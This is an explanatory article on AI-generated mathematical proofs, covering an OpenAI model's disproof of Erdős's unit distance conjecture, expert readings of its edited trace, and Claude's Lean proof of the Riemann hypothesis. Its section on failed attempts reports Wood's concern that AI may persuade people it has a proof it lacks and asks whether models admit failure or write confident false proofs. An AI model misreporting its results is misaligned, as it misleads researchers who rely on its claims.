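The model kept the primes fixed and enlarged the number system. A number field extends the ordinary fractions with solutions to polynomial equations, and its degree measures how much it adds. Adding *i* gives a field of degree 2, where the prime 101 splits into one mirror-image pair, (10 + *i*)(10 − *i*). In a suitable field of degree 2*f*, 101 splits into *f* such pairs, so the number of combinations grows exponentially with *f*.

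The numbers in such a field form a grid in a space of many dimensions, and the proof flattens part of this grid onto the plane in a way that preserves the unit distances. Suppose there are at most *P*^*f* points and at least (*gP*)^*f* unit distances, counting each from both ends. Then

unit distances ≥ (number of points)^(1+δ), where δ = log *g* / log *P*

If *g* stays above 1, δ is the same positive number however large *f* becomes. The numbers in larger number fields are usually more spread out, which would push *g* below 1. But work by Golod and Shafarevich in 1964 led to infinite sequences of fields in which the spread stays within a limit. The proof uses a sequence in which the chosen primes also split.

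The improvement is small. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified proof in which δ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin of Princeton, a coauthor, has since raised δ to 0.014. Even with that value, 10¹⁰⁰ points would give only about 25 times as many pairs at unit distance as points.

### What the trace contains

OpenAI calls the published trace "abridged". Smithsonian Magazine calls it a "rewritten summary" and reports that OpenAI did not release the original output. Outside experts have therefore had to judge the search from an edited account. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics in one shot, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the proof's presentation.

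The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians who contributed to the remarks, found the trace "deeply interesting". The model tried ideas from many areas of mathematics and dropped most of them quickly. It spent much more effort looking for a counterexample than trying to prove the conjecture. In one passage, it wrote that the best arrangements can always use algebraic numbers, though perhaps of enormous degree. It then suggested that the degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and wrote, "Number fields deserve a closer look." The main idea appears in a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...". After that, Shankar says, the model worked towards the proof quite methodically.

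The mathematician Schoenfeld filmed also dropped bad ideas quickly. The preference for a counterexample is hard to explain as imitation of the literature, since most of the literature favoured Erdős's side. Shankar takes the preference as a sign of some mixture of good intuition, willingness to try long shots, and a leaning towards constructions.

But editing could have produced part of this pattern. Cutting each failed attempt down to a few lines makes the search look quick, and editors who know how the search ended are more likely to keep the attempts that point towards that result. They had less reason to invent failed approaches, so the variety is probably real. The published trace can't show how many mistakes the original contained, how many of them the model caught, or how long it spent on ideas that failed.

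### Where people turned back

Sawin explains why a person might have tried the right kind of construction and given up. The natural first step is to replace Erdős's number field with another fixed one and take more and more points. Any fixed field gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that the choice matters. The improvement appears only when the degree of the field grows and the primes stay small. Simon and Newell's rules of thumb would be little help, because the intermediate steps don't look promising.

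Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample himself, using fields of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that takes a lot of time and often fails. Mathematicians can set up such a construction in many ways, varying the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much splitting they require. He suggests that AI systems can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed.

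Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, says a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, expect other number fields to help, and know enough about the theory of those fields to finish the proof. He thinks AI often gets its most surprising results by persevering with approaches that a person would decide weren't worth the time.

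A column for the Mathematical Association of America likewise credits the model's assumption that Erdős was wrong and its persistence in applying known approaches. It adds that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

Melanie Matchett Wood, another number theorist, thinks the experts who studied the proof could have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one. But nobody had a reason to bring them together. If she is right, the model had an advantage partly because it tried at all, which is little evidence of whether its individual steps were better than a person's.

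OpenAI's model also had to recognize the successful attempt without outside help, on a problem where intermediate results showed little sign of progress. Persistence alone wouldn't have been enough, because a program that only keeps trying needs someone else to identify the attempt that works.

### Gowers and the search for hints

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, at first thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had instead found a counterexample. He could imagine a computer doing that by "trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", though he doesn't claim this is what happened.

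To make the comparison more precise, he measures the difficulty of a proof by the hints that an expert would need in order to find it. If the shortest useful set of hints takes *k* bits to write down, and the expert then needs time *t* to finish, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

The first term is there because a solver without hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities. Ten bits of hints would mean about a thousand possibilities, and thirty bits about a billion. For the unit distance problem, Gowers suggests three hints:

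1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Try number fields of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

The third came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but might not be enough. The first is a single yes-or-no choice, though Gowers gives it extra weight because few people would have expected it. He guesses that the whole list is fairly short, and shorter than the list for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture. That proof needed several surprising ideas.

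On this account, the failed attempts in the trace are a search among possible hints. Gowers sees no obvious sign in the trace that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but he adds that a lot of "actual thought" might lie behind each step it writes down. If so, the model could have rejected many possibilities for each line it wrote, and counting only the written failed attempts would make its search look more efficient than it was.

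A later test gives his account some support. According to Understanding AI, University of Michigan researcher Xiao Ma found that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture after a small hint. The model could evidently carry out most of the argument, and the hint shortened its search.

### Choices that the trace barely explains

The model's proof was harder than it needed to be. There had to be enough combinations of factors to outweigh the spread of the number field. The model used many primes and took each factor once, so each pair offered two choices. But requiring more primes to split can end the sequence of fields, so the model had to balance the number of primes against the spread.

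Sawin noticed that one prime is enough if its factors can appear many times. There are *k* + 1 ways to divide *k* copies between a factor and its mirror image, and *k* can be as large as one likes. The balancing was unnecessary even with many primes, because Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published a method for building such a sequence with infinitely many primes that split.

The model also built its fields in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write out. Alon and colleagues looked for the reason in the trace and found one line about possible "nuisances" with steps of degree 2. They call the reason unclear. The original trace may have contained more, the model may have made the choice in its hidden computation, or it may have kept the first version that worked.

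These detours are weak evidence against plain copying, since a model that had copied the published theorem could have used it at full strength. But Kambhampati's approximate retrieval would also produce imperfect copies. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks the trace suggests that the model drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood complains that the proof doesn't properly credit earlier work. Most of the parts were already in the literature, but nobody had combined them for this problem. If retrieval can do that, it includes much of what mathematicians mean by having an idea.

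### The attempts that found nothing

After checking the first proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computation. According to Understanding AI, the model succeeded only half the time even with the largest token budget.

This figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the edited trace. It makes pure luck an unlikely explanation, since at that rate five attempts would include at least one success about 97% of the time. But half of the longest searches still ended without a proof, and a trace from one of them would make a valuable comparison. Number fields might never appear in it, or they might appear and be dropped too early.

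Wood worries more broadly that a celebrated success "does not show us all the times" AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. She warns that in many cases it will be easier for AI to persuade people that it has a proof than to find one.

In its next large release, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

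The other 3,600 or so problems matter for judging self-correction, which depends on whether the model recognized and reported that it had failed or wrote a confident false proof. Neither the 9% figure nor the three withdrawals show how often each happened, and the withdrawals concern only manuscripts that OpenAI had chosen to publish. The sign error does show that a mistake can survive to the final version of a proof, where it can't be excused as part of the search.

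### Solving and understanding

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton have attacked the October release on different grounds. In 1979 they argued with Alan Perlis that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this to OpenAI's manuscripts, some of which came with machine-checked proofs in Lean. They raise three objections:

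- The formal statement may not express the problem that people cared about.
- The checking software may have faults of its own.
- A proof that nobody can read teaches nobody anything, even if it is correct.

They also complain that a Lean proof leaves out "the false starts, inadequate definitions, counterexamples" that drive mathematics forward. Lakatos made a similar complaint about textbooks, and they quote him. They recommend that AI companies choose one result, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions about it.

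The third objection has wide support in a milder form. According to *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), 25 Fields medallists signed an open letter in September that called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) adds that proof served for centuries as a substitute measure of understanding, which is hard to assess directly, but that it has become a less reliable measure over the past 50 years or so.

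The unit distance proof is a good counterexample to the strong form of the objection. Mathematicians read it, shortened it, improved its bound and, as Smithsonian Magazine reports, used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems. Bloom asks whether it taught them something about geometry and answers with "a moderated yes". Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another AI proof that experts have worked through, and one mathematician called its implications "staggering". DeMillo and Lipton could answer that human readers turned these proofs into mathematics. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) accepts the 1979 claim that acceptance is social but rejects the 1979 view of where the social process would end up.

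The objection is mainly about what mathematicians gain from a proof, and a solver can reason well yet produce one that nobody else can follow. Whether the model understood the number theory is a separate question, which can't be settled by a Lean certificate or by readers' confusion.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis takes this separation further. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, gives the best possible bound on the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given number. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

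The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, and their checks answer two of DeMillo and Lipton's objections. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. The objection about readability still stands. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

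No reasoning trace appears to have come with the proof. Romero, Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*) and Mowshowitz (2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*) describe only the code and a short announcement. The announcement includes a timeline and Alpöge's account of who led when. He writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting and found the right comparison, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This is a participant's recollection, and it includes little about what Claude tried and dropped.

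The code doesn't show the mistakes that Claude made and repaired along the way, because a proof checker rejects false steps. The checker does accept true steps that contribute nothing, so some of the 17 million lines may be left over from approaches that led nowhere. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously.

The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In an earlier result, Anthropic reported that Claude had raised the share known to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. MindStudio says that copies of Claude tried roughly 650 approaches that failed before one worked. That number may not be reliable, because MindStudio misdescribes the result, but hundreds of failed attempts would fit what Shankar saw in the unit distance trace.

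### What a correct proof establishes

A proof justifies a theorem no matter how someone found it, so a correct proof could in principle come from an unreliable process and a lot of luck. But a correct solution to an open problem rules out some explanations. OpenAI's model can't have recited an existing disproof of Erdős's conjecture, because there wasn't one. It also did more than imitate the style of an argument, since specialists checked the argument and found it valid. And because the model worked alone and succeeded in about half of its longest attempts, something in its process must have separated the right idea from the many wrong ones.

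The model may have chosen number fields by comparing its options in the text, or its hidden computation may have settled on them before it wrote "Suppose optimistically that...". Bogdan and colleagues' method could help distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI could cut the original trace just before that paragraph, let the model continue a hundred times, and count how often it still finds the proof. OpenAI could then delete the earlier dead ends and repeat the test. If the success rate fell, that would show the failed attempts had helped the model find the answer. Outsiders can't run this experiment because they have neither the model nor the original trace.
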